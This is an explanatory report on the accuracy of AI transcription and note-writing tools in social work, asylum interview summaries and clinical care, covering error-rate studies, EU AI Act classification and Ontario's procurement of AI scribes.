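In social work, the software also listens to the conversation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of these tools, in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities who had used the tools, and senior staff who had bought or evaluated them. The interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025 in England and Scotland and covered adults' and children's care, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation. According to CARE (2026), a Christian charity, 85 local authorities use the tools.

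Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* says that almost all the social workers reported meaningful benefits. They spent less time on administration, and some said that this improved their work-life balance and their relationships with the people they supported. These gains matter because a social worker who types during a visit gives the family less attention, and one who writes the note from memory that evening will also leave things out.

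Errors made by AI transcription tools in social work included false details and passages of "gibberish". In some cases, CARE reports, the tools mistakenly put warnings of suicidal thoughts into official records. This would be a major error in almost any case, because it could lead a colleague to intervene in a crisis that does not exist, and a later reader who wants to remove the warning would have to show that something was never said. Interviews with 39 people cannot show how often this happens. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that practitioners varied widely in how accurate they thought the tools were and disagreed about who was responsible for oversight.

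Social workers are fully accountable for what AI tools write, despite a lack of training and guidance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* warns that they could face professional or legal consequences for an inaccurate note. Councils have mostly evaluated how much time the tools save, a measure that improves when social workers skip checking the notes, and have paid less attention to how the tools affect the people in care.

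The institute does not want councils to give up the tools. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article by one of its staff, argues that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people if they come with proper regulation, testing and guidance.

### How a summary can mislead without a false sentence

A two-page summary is 4% of the length of a 50-page transcript, so even a perfect one leaves out most of the detail. If the model chooses badly what to keep, the omission can do as much damage as a false statement.

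In a hypothetical asylum case, a woman says at a short first interview that police detained her in March. At the main interview she says May. Thirty pages later in the transcript, she explains that they detained her twice, and that the first interviewer had asked only about the first time. The summary reads "Police detained the claimant in May", which is true but leaves out her explanation. A decision-maker who compares it with the first interview finds two different dates and may conclude that she is making the story up. A model could easily drop the explanation, because it is short, comes late and looks like a digression.

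Social work has the same problem. Suppose a mother talks for 40 minutes about her housing and her seven-year-old son's school attendance. The boy mentions once that he sleeps in his shoes when his stepfather is home, and an experienced social worker would stop the conversation there. A note under the headings "Housing", "Education" and "Health" can leave this remark out even if every line is accurate.

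Losing a single important detail can affect the outcome of a case. If a case depends on five details and a summary has an independent 95% chance of keeping each one, only about 77% of summaries will keep all five. The average retention rate across all the details in the transcript could still look excellent, since most of them don't affect the decision.

Omissions also take much more work to check for than false statements. A reader can check a sentence in the summary against one passage in the transcript, but finding what is missing requires reading the whole transcript with a sense of what matters, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The Home Office's designers left references to the transcript out of the trial version to keep it simple, and some users complained. References would make false statements easier to catch, but they would not reveal that the woman's explanation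 was missing, because they lead only to passages the model had already selected.

The Home Office's marking form is stricter about inconsistencies than omissions. Specialists score each summary on five criteria, including relevance, which covers whether it left out the most important facts. According to a freedom of information reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores two or below for consistency. A low relevance score alone is not enough for a summary to fail. A specialist might still judge a summary useless because it omits the main basis of the claim, but one that covers the story well and leaves out a single decisive explanation could pass.

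Asylum claimants are best placed to notice when a summary of their interview omits a detail they gave. They can correct the interview record, but the Home Office does not tell them about the summary or let them see it. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), commissioned by Open Rights Group, raised a possible breach of data protection law if applicants cannot correct inaccurate summaries. Showing claimants the summary would take time, and many would need an interpreter or a lawyer to go through it with them, but it would add a check by someone who knows the whole story and has every reason to read carefully.

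Caseworkers also select what to keep from an interview, and one who spends 72 minutes on a long transcript will forget much of it. The tool should arguably be compared with that caseworker rather than with a perfect reader, but the Home Office has not published such a comparison. Even if the model omitted no more than caseworkers do, it could omit the same kind of detail, such as an explanation given late in an interview, for claimants across the country.

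### Whether a summary only prepares a decision

The Home Office argues in its defence that the summary helps the decision-maker but does not make the decision. The European Union's AI Act contains a detailed rule on this distinction. The Act does not govern the British cases, which are decided under British law now that the United Kingdom has left the EU. The dispute over those cases concerns data protection, equality duties and the government's own AI Playbook. According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office has confirmed that it did not follow the Playbook's principles. The EU rule is still useful for thinking about when help becomes influence.

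The Act places extra duties on high-risk AI systems. Many of these have uses listed in an annex, which covers eight areas, including migration and border control and access to essential public services (HumanXAI, 2026). One listed use is helping an authority to examine asylum applications. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, which the law firm Cuatrecasas sets out. The illustrative examples in the table do not come from the Act.

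| Condition | Would probably qualify | Would probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Copying a claimant's name and date of birth into set fields | Choosing which parts of an account to report |
| Improves the result of finished human work | Correcting the grammar in a social worker's own notes | Writing the notes from a recording |
| Detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment | Showing a manager that one office refuses far more claims than others | Recommending a refusal because similar claims failed |
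| Performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Indexing a transcript by page and topic | Scoring how credible the claimant is |

The exemption does not cover listed systems that profile people, which are always high-risk, as ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* explains. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. A summary that only condenses what a claimant said probably falls outside this definition. If the vendor adds a consistency score or a self-harm risk flag, the tool starts to evaluate the person and is much more likely to count as profiling.

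The company that supplies a system decides for itself whether the system is exempt, according to the law firm Freshfields. The company must document its assessment and enter the system in a public database, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026). The duties for listed systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

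The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. In the draft, the Commission interprets the four conditions for exemption narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A system also does not qualify if it is part of a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The law firm Gowling WLG adds that a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding a disclaimer or describing the product narrowly.

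An interview summary can reasonably be called preparatory. It comes before the assessment, recommends no outcome, and leaves the transcript available to a decision-maker who must read it. The Act's recitals list file handling, including text and speech processing, as an example of a preparatory task. If an official may ask a junior colleague for a two-page outline before opening a thick file, an outline written by software seems no more like a decision than the colleague's.

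Asylum decisions often depend on credibility, and credibility depends on details, so whoever chooses the details has done part of the assessment. The legal opinion makes a similar point in a passage quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network, which distinguishes indexing or organising a source from creating new text for the decision-maker to consider. According to the recital that mentions file handling, such tasks are exempt because their possible impact on the later assessment is very low. It is hard to say the same of a tool when specialists removed 9% of its summaries before anyone could use them.

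The second argument is stronger for a summary like the Home Office's. The first depends on the decision-maker reading the transcript closely enough to form an independent view, but the tool's main selling point is that it cuts the time spent on the transcript by a third. An index that sends the reader to specific pages would have a better claim to the exemption. So might a summary that the decision-maker sees only after writing down a provisional view, though it would save much less time. Under the US test for high-impact AI, a related question is whether an output is a principal basis for a decision.

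The exemption in Article 6(3) might not be relevant to a social work tool, because it applies only to systems on the high-risk list. The list includes software that helps a public authority decide who is eligible for essential services, but it may not include a general product for writing up home visits, even if a court later uses the notes to help decide where a child should live.

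## How often clinical notes drafted by AI are wrong

Researchers have measured error rates in AI-drafted clinic notes far more often than in asylum summaries or social workers' records. Published rates for these notes range from under 2% to almost 97%. Products differ, but much of this range comes from how researchers count errors. Some studies report the share of sentences that contain an error and others the share of notes, and reviewers disagree about which flaws count as errors.

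### Errors per sentence and errors per note

The figure under 2% comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), in which Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations between doctors and actors. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). They classed 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

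A company could truthfully advertise that more than 98% of these sentences contained no hallucination. The table converts the same counts into figures per note.

| Measure | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Notes with at least one, if errors are independent | 35% | 98% |

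So "98% accurate" and "most notes contain an error" can describe the same notes. The last row applies the earlier sentence-to-document formula to notes of about 29 sentences and transcripts of about 110. The true shares of documents with errors are probably lower, because errors cluster in some documents.

The notes had 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination is more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were much more common overall.

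These averages mix good and bad set-ups. The researchers, who were developing a commercial product, tried 18 ways of producing a note. In one, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. The 25 notes produced this way contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

A smaller experiment shows how much errors cluster. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two commercial scribes, in 2024 or earlier, on 11 scripts based on real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's lines, a medical resident read the doctor's, and the residents then looked for errors in the drafts. They found 127 in 44 drafts, or 2.9 per draft. If the errors had been independent, about 94% of drafts would have contained at least one, but only 70% did. Thirteen drafts had no errors, and the other 31 averaged four each. The researchers did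 not grade severity, so the 70% includes drafts faulted for problems such as dwelling on irrelevant steroid injections. The scripts were also easier for a scribe to follow than real visits, in which patients mumble and interrupt.

### What counts as a serious error

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot with real patients at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. In the pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of their own drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and information from the visit that the scribe had garbled or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They had no concerns about 68%.

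The physicians also rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 5. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error scored 4 or 5, meaning it risked serious harm if nobody corrected it. In its preprint abstract, *Quality of clinical notes created by ambient-listening generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) had instead reported that 2.5% of notes had serious errors and "over 80%" were free of significant errors. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, since 2.5% with serious errors would leave 97.5% without. The final version's 5.3% and 94.7% add up to 100% and match its detailed table. The preprint's 2.5% equals the share of drafts with a serious hallucination (nine of 356), so it may have left out the other kinds of error.

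At a rate of 5.3%, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts would have contained a serious error. Allowing only for sampling error, the true number could be between about 260 and 620. The rated drafts also may not be typical, because the physicians had volunteered for the pilot and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested. They judged the drafts against their own memory of the visit, so they probably missed some omissions.

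The severity ratings depend on which use of the note the physician had in mind. A note that wrongly recorded diabetes scored 4. One that wrongly said the patient was taking methadone, a drug often used to treat opioid addiction, scored 3, and one that attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient scored 2. Those scores may be right for the patient's next appointment, but if a life insurer or a family court later reads the record, the methadone error could matter more than the diabetes error.

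### Why omissions are harder to notice

Omissions made up 83% of the errors in one of the two products Biro tested and 54% in the other. Biro suggests that omissions are the hardest errors for clinicians to find because catching them depends on recall. A doctor who reads "the patient takes methadone" only has to recognise that it is wrong, but to notice that the note leaves out a drug allergy, the doctor has to remember the allergy unprompted, perhaps after seeing several other patients.

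An omission can be hard to notice from the rest of the note. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI scribes tend to fill gaps with plausible language, so the note still reads coherently. Like the software that drafts police reports, scribes also miss whatever nobody says aloud. If a doctor sees a swollen ankle but doesn't mention it, a study that checks notes against transcripts can't count it as an omission, but the next doctor still won't know about it.

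Software also misses omissions, even with the whole transcript available, so forgetting is only part of the problem. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion study of language models used as checkers. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling clean notes from notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the notes had missing content. As with the asylum summaries, finding what is missing takes judgement as well as memory. The researchers got better results by having the software list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of their two methods still caught only 37% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of clean notes.

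### One note in three

*One note in three*, a preprint from August 2026, is mainly a census of errors made by three commercial scribes. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the products in June and August 2026 and collected 565 notes. Of these consultations, 57 came from the collection of mock British appointments that Asgari and colleagues used, and 45 were American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, most of which include details that scribes tend to get wrong.

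They used language models to find and verify the errors:

1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times. Eleven passes each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the last looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model discarded the candidates it rated unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, read the full note and transcript for each candidate. Their instructions were to reject it if they could defensibly do so.
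4. If the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

Only 618 candidate errors remained, about one in ten. They appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (margin of error 27% to 36%). Many were repeats, and the researchers estimate that they represent about 265 distinct errors.

Two clinicians then checked samples without knowing which candidates the models had accepted. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 accepted errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. The samples also included candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all of these genuine too (nine of nine and four of four). This suggests that the models rejected many real errors and that the estimate of one in three is too low. Fox and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that clinicians tend to agree when they are shown a suspected error.

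The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. One note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps. Another patient had chest pain and gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies. The note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the products also recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations.

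Invented dates were also common. A patient said that the pain "started yesterday", and the note gave the onset as 9 August 2026. This resembles the "1 January" in the earlier disability claim example. The models that verified the errors rated only two of the 44 in this group as highly important, although 12 were critical in a separate clinical grading. Neither grading could account for a benefit claim that the patient might make years later.

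The test was harsh in that none of the products had access to a patient record. When a name was inaudible, the scribes tended to invent one, such as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, for one patient. Many clinics connect the scribe to the record, which would supply the patient's name and the visit date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

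The rate also differed between products, at 21%, 40% and 42%. Fox and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking. The product with the lowest rate received typed transcripts, so it could not make speech recognition errors, while the other two worked from audio.

### How the reviewer's instructions change the rate

The researchers then tested how much their strictness had affected the result. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 candidate errors, and told it this time to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note went on file, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

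| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient about what to accept | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing one instruction raised the share of accepted candidate errors from 9.3% to 79.0%. The second review accepted every error that the strict panel had accepted and 889 more, so random variation can't explain the difference. Even under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. The "one note in three" figure therefore reflects a demanding standard of proof as applied by one particular pair of models.

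A clinic needs something like the 96.5% figure to estimate how much editing its doctors will have to do, and the 27.8% figure to estimate how often a draft contains an error that is hard to dispute, so neither is the true error rate.

The standard also affects which kinds of error seem common. When a correct fact was under the wrong heading, such as an allergy listed in the family history, the strict panel counted it as an error in 4% of the sampled cases, since one can always argue that the fact is in the note. The other review counted 88% as errors. In the full census, the strict panel accepted 25% of suspected fabrications but only 6% of suspected omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, it had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

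This largely explains why omissions make up only 23% of the errors in the census, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier studies that relied on human reviewers. The disagreement nearly disappears when studies report the share of notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15% of notes, and the physicians at Davis found them in 18%.

Research by one scribe vendor, cited by Fox and colleagues, shows the same effect. The flagged rate for a set of notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences as errors. A buyer who hears only "9%" cannot tell that it excludes those inferences.

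### Whether human notes are better

Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note, and they conclude that their best set-ups do better than people. Over 25 notes, one of these set-ups produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. But the figures for human-written notes come from different reviewers, and a change of reviewer alone can double the measured rate. The researchers also refined their instructions to GPT-4 on the same consultations they used to measure the improvement, so part of the gain may not carry over to new patients.

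A comparison is fairer when the same people rate both kinds of note without knowing which is which. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs health care for American veterans, made the largest comparison of this kind. University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes on a modified PDQI-9, a standard scale for the quality of medical notes, with up to five points for each of ten criteria, such as accuracy and thoroughness. The human notes scored higher for all five visits. HealthDay (2026) reports that the gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where humans averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3.

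Other researchers have used versions of the same scale and found little difference, or a small advantage for AI. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, by Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, compared notes by the scribe company Suki with notes by specialists for 97 real visits from October 2024. All the authors had commercial ties to Suki. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial evaluation, compared 18 pairs of notes.

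| Comparison | Who wrote the human notes | AI score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHA, back pain case | Clinicians working from a recording | 20.3 out of 50 | 43.8 out of 50 |
| Palm and colleagues | Specialists working from a recording | 4.20 out of 5 | 4.25 out of 5 |
| Outpatient trial | Clinicians, as part of their normal work | 37.06 out of 40 | 34.6 out of 40 |

The studies' results conflict even on thoroughness. It was the scribes' weakest area in the VHA comparison, at 1.23 points below the human notes, but their strongest in the Suki study, at 0.43 points above. Sound quality is one likely reason. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the recorded VHA visits included accented speech, one had background noise and one had people speaking through masks. The Hospitalist reports that the gap was wider with noise and masks. Palm and colleagues, by contrast, excluded recordings with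 very poor audio. The VHA result also covers 11 products, some of which may be much worse than Suki's.

The results of these comparisons depend as much on who writes the human notes as on which product is tested. The outpatient trial compared its AI scribe's notes with those clinicians normally write, presumably in a hurry. The VHA's clinicians knew that they were taking part in a study and had no patients waiting. In the Suki study, a single specialist wrote all the human notes for each field. Both reviewers in obstetrics and gynaecology strongly preferred the human notes, while the reviewers in general medicine, orthopaedics and cardiology preferred the AI's. That may only mean that the obstetrics specialist wrote unusually good notes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of AI notes with those of professional human scribes over 710 emergency department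 visits. Quality was similar for adults, but the AI's notes on children were worse.

An overall score also depends on which qualities the scale measures and how it weights them. Palm and colleagues give ten criteria equal weight, and the scribe lost 0.67 points for being wordy. On the average of the nine criteria other than brevity, the scribe wins by 4.25 to 4.23. Brevity may matter more to a doctor with many notes to read than to a specialist who wants the full history.

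Nor do raters necessarily agree about which notes are good. Palm and colleagues report high agreement between reviewers, generally above 0.7. Yet Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency notes in which two ratings of the same note on this scale had a correlation of only 0.07. Both can be true, because Palm and colleagues use a measure that compares the spread of the reviewers' scores with the spread that random scores would have:

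agreement = 1 − (variance of the scores ÷ variance of random scores)

Random scores from 1 to 5 have a variance of 2. Two reviewers who differ by one point have a variance of 0.5, so their agreement is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. If each reviewer tossed a coin to give every note a 4 or a 5, without reading it, their agreement would still average 0.88. Scores on this scale tend to cluster near the top. For example, physicians and psychologists in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* gave their own scribe's notes an average of 4.3.

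The most consistent result is that humans score higher on accuracy. They did so in the VHA comparison, in the Suki study (4.13 to 3.98) and in the outpatient trial (4.83 to 4.67), even though the AI scribe did better overall in that trial. Humans also scored higher on correctness in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (4.90 to 4.52), a study of the notes that emergency doctors write when they hand over a patient. Reviewers in the Suki study found hallucinations in 31% of the AI's notes and 20% of the specialists'. This evidence suggests that, when the audio is clear, AI scribes write fuller notes than people do but get slightly more of the content wrong.

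All these comparisons use drafts or separately written notes, but the note in a patient's record should be a draft that a clinician has corrected. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that no research had yet examined these edited notes.

### Whether patients have come to harm

None of these studies traced an error to an injured patient, and most could not have, because they used scripts, actors or old recordings. The physicians at Davis rated only how much harm an error might cause. Anderson's own 2025 study of five scribes, which also relied on judgements of potential harm, found an average of three errors per simulated case that could cause moderate to severe harm.

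There are no public malpractice cases involving AI scribes, according to Healthcare Dive. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer, told the site that this "doesn't mean there are zero", since such lawsuits take a long time. An injury may also be hard to connect to a scribe. If a draft leaves out a drug the patient takes and another doctor prescribes something that interacts with it, the case will look like a prescribing error.

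Few researchers have looked for harm to patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of AI-written medical summaries, only one of which analysed risks to patients. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomised trial of two products, covered about 15,000 visits in which doctors used a scribe, but it assessed safety and accuracy by surveying the doctors, not by auditing the notes.

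Pilots are unlikely to reveal harm because they cover too few notes. Suppose that 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as at Davis, that doctors catch 90% of these errors, and that one in 100 of those they miss injures someone. The last two figures are invented. A pilot with 7,545 notes would then expect 0.4 injuries, and its organisers could reasonably report none. A health system with ten million notes a year would expect more than 500. The real number depends heavily on how many errors doctors catch, which takes separate experiments to measure. Doctors at Davis left 15% of the 960 drafts with editing data unchanged.

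### What newer models have changed

The best evidence of progress comes from the mock British consultations, which several research teams have used. BART, an older language model, averaged 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions per note on them, according to a study that Asgari and colleagues cite. GPT-4 averaged 0.42 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, which is almost 90% less false content and about 40% fewer omissions. These percentages are rough because different reviewers checked the notes, but differences between reviewers probably don't account for all of a 90% drop.

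It is harder to tell how error rates have changed since 2023. Asgari and colleagues' counts imply that up to 35% of GPT-4's notes contained a hallucination. On the same collection of consultations, Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 43% of the notes from 2026. But they included other kinds of error and used a different standard of proof, so the higher figure does not show that scribes have got worse. Palm and colleagues called their notes from October 2024 "already somewhat outdated" a year later, but did not test a newer version.

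Error rates also depend on how the model is used, so a better model may not produce a better note. Using the same version of GPT-4, Asgari and colleagues cut major omissions across 25 notes from 24 to 10 by rewriting the instructions. When they added the step that extracted facts first, major omissions rose to 47 and major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25. A company could make either kind of change in a routine update without telling the clinics that use its product.

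Newer models also affect how errors are measured. In a pilot for the census, Fox and colleagues used older models as reviewers, and these accepted 37% of candidate errors, compared with 10% in the census itself. The notes and the search method were different too, so the reviewers may not explain the whole gap. To find out whether a scribe has improved, a clinic would need to put the old and new notes through the same review. Fox and colleagues have published their instructions and software, and the models cost about $530 for 565 notes, or less than a dollar each. But none of the three products provided a version number, so if a repeat test gives a different result, the clinic may not be able to tell which update caused it.

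## How Ontario chose AI scribes for its doctors

Few doctors have time to test an AI scribe before they buy one. In Ontario, the province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, did it for them. It invited vendors to bid for places on an approved list. The list took effect on 27 April 2025 and runs for three years, with an option for a fourth, according to *Tender-20123*, the agency's page on the scheme. Doctors can still buy a scribe that isn't on the list. But OntarioMD, which helps the province's doctors with digital tools and took part in the selection, assured them that the process had been "rigorous, open, and competitive".

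The Auditor General of Ontario's special report *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) describes how the first 20 vendors got onto the list.

### A pass mark of 371 out of 530

In the first stage, vendors had to attest that their products met the mandatory requirements, such as security controls and comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators scored the remaining bids out of 530. The pass mark was 371, or 70%.

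| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including 10 points for controls on bias | 130 | 89 |
| Security, including outside audits and risk assessments | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract without changes | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and handling several speakers | 47 | 43 |
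| Business, such as training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy was worth 4% of the points a vendor could earn, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. Presence covered where the vendor had its headquarters, who owned it, its local partners and its experience in the province. A vendor could also earn more than twice as many points for signing the contract without changes as for producing accurate notes.

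No criterion had a minimum score. If the average approved vendor had scored zero for accuracy, it would still have had 393 points, above the 371 needed to get on the list. But a bidder with no presence in Ontario lost 159 of the 530 available points, so it needed full marks on everything else. Heidi Health, a large Australian vendor, was missing from the original list. Its *Committed to Canadian Clinicians* attributes this to a preference for companies with headquarters in Canada. Heidi has an interest in that explanation, but the scoring makes it plausible.

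The 4% slightly understates the weight given to accuracy. The mandatory requirements also covered the quality of the notes, and the points for clinical format were partly for monitoring and improving accuracy. But vendors themselves vouched that they met the requirements on note quality, and a process for monitoring and improving accuracy may not produce accurate notes. Evaluators marked notes that the product had written for only one of the 51 scored requirements.

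Supply Ontario also relied on the vendors' own statements for much of the security evidence. Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted no outside security audit or certification, and five submitted no assessments of security threats and privacy risks, although all 20 declared that they had the necessary documents. Evaluators accepted the vendors' confirmation that patient data stayed in Canada without asking for proof. The bidding rules let vendors name a later date for supplying security documents, but a doctor would not learn this from the tender page, where Supply Ontario says that vendors "were required to provide" at least one recognised certification.

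### The test

Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their products, returned the notes and signed a statement that nobody had edited the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, a provincial health agency, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

| Problem | Approved vendors | Example |
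|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 9 of 20 | The note says "no masses found", though nobody had mentioned masses |
| Wrong information | 12 of 20 | The note names a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed |
| Missing details in at least one note | 17 of 20 | The note leaves out key facts about the patient's mental health |
| Missing details in both notes | 6 of 20 | As above |

Every approved product had at least one of these problems. Some invented a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. An invented "No masses found" could be worse, because the next doctor may conclude that someone has already examined the patient for lumps.

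The last two rows explain why published accounts of the test disagree. C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), which summarizes a meeting where the auditor general, Shelley Spence, presented her findings, says that 30% of products produced incomplete notes. That figure counts only the products that left out details in both notes, while 85% left out details in at least one.

### What two recordings can show

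All 20 products worked from the same recordings, so one indistinct drug name could account for all 12 errors. The result for prescriptions therefore does not mean that scribes get the drug wrong in 60% of consultations.

The test also provides little evidence about which product is best. Eleven products left out mental health details in one note and six in both, so 23 of the 40 notes (57.5%) had such a gap. If every product had a 57.5% chance of leaving out such details in each note, about seven would fail twice, ten once and four not at all. The actual numbers were six, eleven and three. The three products with no gaps may be better than the others, but chance would explain the result just as well.

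Finding no serious errors in two recordings would also be weak evidence. A scribe that makes a serious error in 30% of consultations has a 49% chance of making none in two recordings. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, a product needs about 29 recordings in a row with no serious error. For 20 vendors that is 580 notes, about as many as in Fox and colleagues' census, which cost $530. The models they used did not exist when Ontario ran its test, but Supply Ontario could use them for its next test, with clinicians checking a sample.

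Vendors produced the notes unobserved, so they could also have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. If a product writes a clean note 30% of the time, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one clean note. The vendor could still truthfully sign the statement, because nobody had edited the note. Spence raised the risk of repeated attempts but did not report that any vendor had made them. This possibility makes good results less convincing, but it makes bad results more convincing, because vendors had the chance to catch the errors before submitting.

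Spence recommended live demonstrations, which would prevent this kind of selection. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, Canada Health Infoway used them when choosing vendors for a national programme that funds scribe licences for up to 10,000 clinicians. But a live demonstration of two consultations is still a very small sample. Supply Ontario could learn more by opening an ordinary account with each vendor and testing the product on a few dozen recordings that the vendor has never heard.

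The test showed even less about bias. A scribe might misunderstand patients with some accents more often than others, but Supply Ontario asked vendors only to describe how they controlled bias, not to provide test results. An evaluator would need about 200 recorded consultations with each of two accents to have a good chance of detecting that a scribe makes errors in 20% of consultations with one and 10% with the other.

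### The minister's reply and the age of the tools

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that doctors make the final decisions. He said the errors arose in testing, at the stage "where we're reviewing the various scribes", as quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. He also said that scribes save doctors about five hours of clerical work a week, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*.

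The errors occurred in testing, but every product in the auditor's results later won approval. Spence doesn't mention any requirement that vendors fix the faults before doctors could buy their products. Officials say that about 5,000 Ontario physicians use scribes and that they know of no reports of harm to patients, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. That is only mildly reassuring, because such harm is hard to trace to a scribe.

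Will Falk, a Toronto consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care, objected that the auditor had judged "2024-era scribes". In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), he calls the procurement a rare case of government leadership and warns that the alternative is doctors using consumer tools that nobody oversees. Spence does not date the test, but it came before the list took effect in April 2025. The notes were therefore at least a year old when her report appeared, and are poor evidence of how well the same products work now.

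This doesn't answer her criticism of the procurement. If products change within a year, an approval that lasts three years should include further tests. Newer scribes also still make errors, as Fox and colleagues found in mid-2026, and Falk himself says scribes "probably still do" hallucinate. His main defence, like the minister's, is that doctors check the notes.

### Whether review makes accuracy less important at purchase

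Privacy arguably deserves more weight than accuracy because doctors review the notes. A doctor can correct the name of a drug before signing, but nobody can take back a leaked recording of a patient describing an assault. This could justify the 130 points for privacy and legal controls, but it can't explain why a vendor's local presence counted for almost eight times as much as the accuracy of its notes.

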